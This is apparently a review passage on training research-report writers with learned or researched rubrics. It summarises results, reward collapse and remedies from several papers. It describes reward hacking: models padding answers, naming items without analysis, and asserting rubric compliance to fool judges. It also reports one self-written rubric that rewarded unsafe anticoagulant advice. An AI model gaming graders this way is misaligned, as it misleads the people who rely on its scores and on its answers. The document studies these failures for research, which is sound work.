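*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did use human judgments, but only to make the rubrics. Sixteen experts compared pairs of reports on 5,651 questions, with at least three experts per pair. The researchers told the experts not to reward length or formatting and listed padding and drift as faults. They had already removed the weaker reports, so many of the choices were close.

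The researchers then trained a model to write a weighted rubric from the question alone. A judge scored both reports with each rubric, and the model received a reward if the experts' choice scored higher and a penalty if it didn't. The model also received rewards for rubrics that another judge considered well designed. The researchers then used rubrics from different sources to train the same report writer, Tongyi-DeepResearch. The table shows how often scores from each kind of rubric matched the choice of most experts on new questions, and how the trained writers scored on DeepResearch Bench.

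| Rubrics | Agreement with experts | Depth | Instruction-following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (writer before this training) | | 38.5 | 47.3 | 41.8 |
| One general rubric | 48.8% | 39.8 | 48.2 | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 60.8% | 39.7 | 48.5 | 43.4 |
| From a model that imitated GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 40.9 | 48.2 | 43.4 |
| From the model trained on preferences | 65.7% | 48.1 | 50.7 | 49.3 |

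The general rubric did no better than guessing. The learned rubrics clearly did better, but they still disagreed with the experts on a third of the pairs. Two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues consider a practical upper limit. The limit may be higher, because the majority view of three experts is less noisy than one expert's view. If the experts' preferences were equally clear on every pair, a perfect judge of their shared opinion would match the majority about 92% of the time. The limit would be 71% only if all experts agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

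The last row shows a surprisingly large gain for rubrics that predicted preferences only about five percentage points better than GPT-5's. Small improvements in the training signal may add up over a long run, but the table has one result per source, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the final reports. The experts' preferences support the rubrics, but they don't show whether people would prefer the trained writer's reports.

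A printed rubric for a report on common network failures scores both depth and focus. It gives weights of 4 and 5 to analysis, and subtracts up to 2 for listing failures without analysis and up to 1 for irrelevant information. The penalty for irrelevance is so small that a writer could fully offset it by scoring two points higher out of ten on one weight-5 criterion.

### Rubrics built by researching the question

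In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model research each question before writing its rubric. The model searched for the facts a good answer needs and for common mistakes, then turned its findings into a list of requirements. A judge marked each requirement as met or not met, and the reward was the share met. The researchers trained an 8B writer on 1,000 questions with rubrics from several sources. ResearchQA, in the table, is a benchmark of scholarly questions with checklist rubrics.

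| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 69.9 | 39.4 |
| Criteria that came with the training questions | 73.2 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5, after research | 73.7 | 43.0 |
| Gemini, after research | 71.7 | 41.5 |
| The writer itself, after three rounds | 72.4 | 39.5 |

GPT-5's rubrics worked about as well as the existing criteria, so they are useful for questions that don't have criteria. But the comparison doesn't include rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without searching, so it can't show how much the searching contributed. The scores also can't be compared directly with those from the other two projects, which used different models and search tools.

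In the last row, the writer produced its own rubrics, trained on them, and then wrote new ones for the next round. One first-round rubric, for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, required the answer to mention overlapping treatment with warfarin and a newer blood thinner. Guidelines recommend switching directly, so the rubric rewarded bad medical advice. The rubrics from the next two rounds corrected this.

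More rounds eventually ruined a larger writer with 30B parameters. Mei and colleagues deliberately continued past the point where they would normally have stopped.

| Round | Average reward in training | Average on three research benchmarks | Rewards at or near 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 25% |

By the fourth round, the writer produced grammatical text that had little to do with the question, yet its training reward was the highest so far. In the fifth round, its answers to any given question were nearly identical, which left no differences to learn from. The researchers propose stopping when the share of extreme rewards exceeds both 15% and twice the previous round's share. This rule would have stopped training after round 3. They checked it only on the two models they had already studied, so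 it still needs testing on others.

### Higher scores for worse answers

Training can also make answers worse without such an obvious collapse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models exploit writing style, especially length, more often than any other feature. The most detailed measurements come from medical and scientific answers, which are shorter than research reports.

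Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They tracked the requirements that the judge newly marked as met during the writer's training. When GPT-4o mini judged answers to medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments at first and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a sixth of the wrongly credited cases, the answer made the main claim but lacked the required reason, contrast or qualification. Rewarding such answers does little to train a writer to add depth.

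The gaps in the rubric remained even with a better judge. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models chose the trained writer on 86% of medical questions when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained writer on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while relevance fell by 1.1, accuracy by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

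The learned rubrics from Lv and colleagues aren't much more balanced. Penalties make up 22% of their criteria but only about 12% of the total weight.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes similar damage in medical answers. Training on the summed scores for separate criteria made answers four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

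Editing answers from before the training revealed the incentive. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. In science, where the criteria required things like derivations, naming a topic did not raise the reward, which is a good reason to write checklist items that require an explanation. But even in science, adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised the reward.

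### Remedies

The same researchers tried several ways to fix the medical training. The table compares scores on the physicians' criteria, which the writer never trained on, with scores on ordinary checklists.

| Reward used in training | Physicians' criteria | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
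| Credit only if a whole group of criteria holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were hardly better, so length wasn't the main problem. Grouping the criteria helped because a writer could no longer make up for missing advice by earning easy points elsewhere in the group. Giving one score for the whole checklist worked as well as the most elaborate method, which is encouraging for rubrics that ask for an overall judgment of depth. All of these writers still did much worse than the untrained one on the physicians' criteria.

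On writing tasks, by contrast, a similar measure of appropriateness rose by 16 points after training on summed criteria, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained writer. The researchers don't know why. Summed criteria also worked slightly better than the rewritten groups on ResearchQA, where broad coverage is part of the goal. Research reports combine expert advice with long-form writing, so it is hard to predict which pattern they would follow.

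Other remedies make the judge harder to fool. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned credit by claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. Their scores fell when a judge regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text. The paper also reports that after 600 training steps in one run, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of questions. Those answers had identical rubric scores, so any further learning on those questions depended on other rewards, such as length penalties.

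*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training, which makes it harder for a writer to rely on a fixed list. Every 20 steps, the researchers grade answers to unfamiliar questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two scores is a warning sign, but it won't show a bias that both judges share. For long reports, it would also help to have people compare a few reports from before and after training, without knowing which are which, and rate focus and depth separately.
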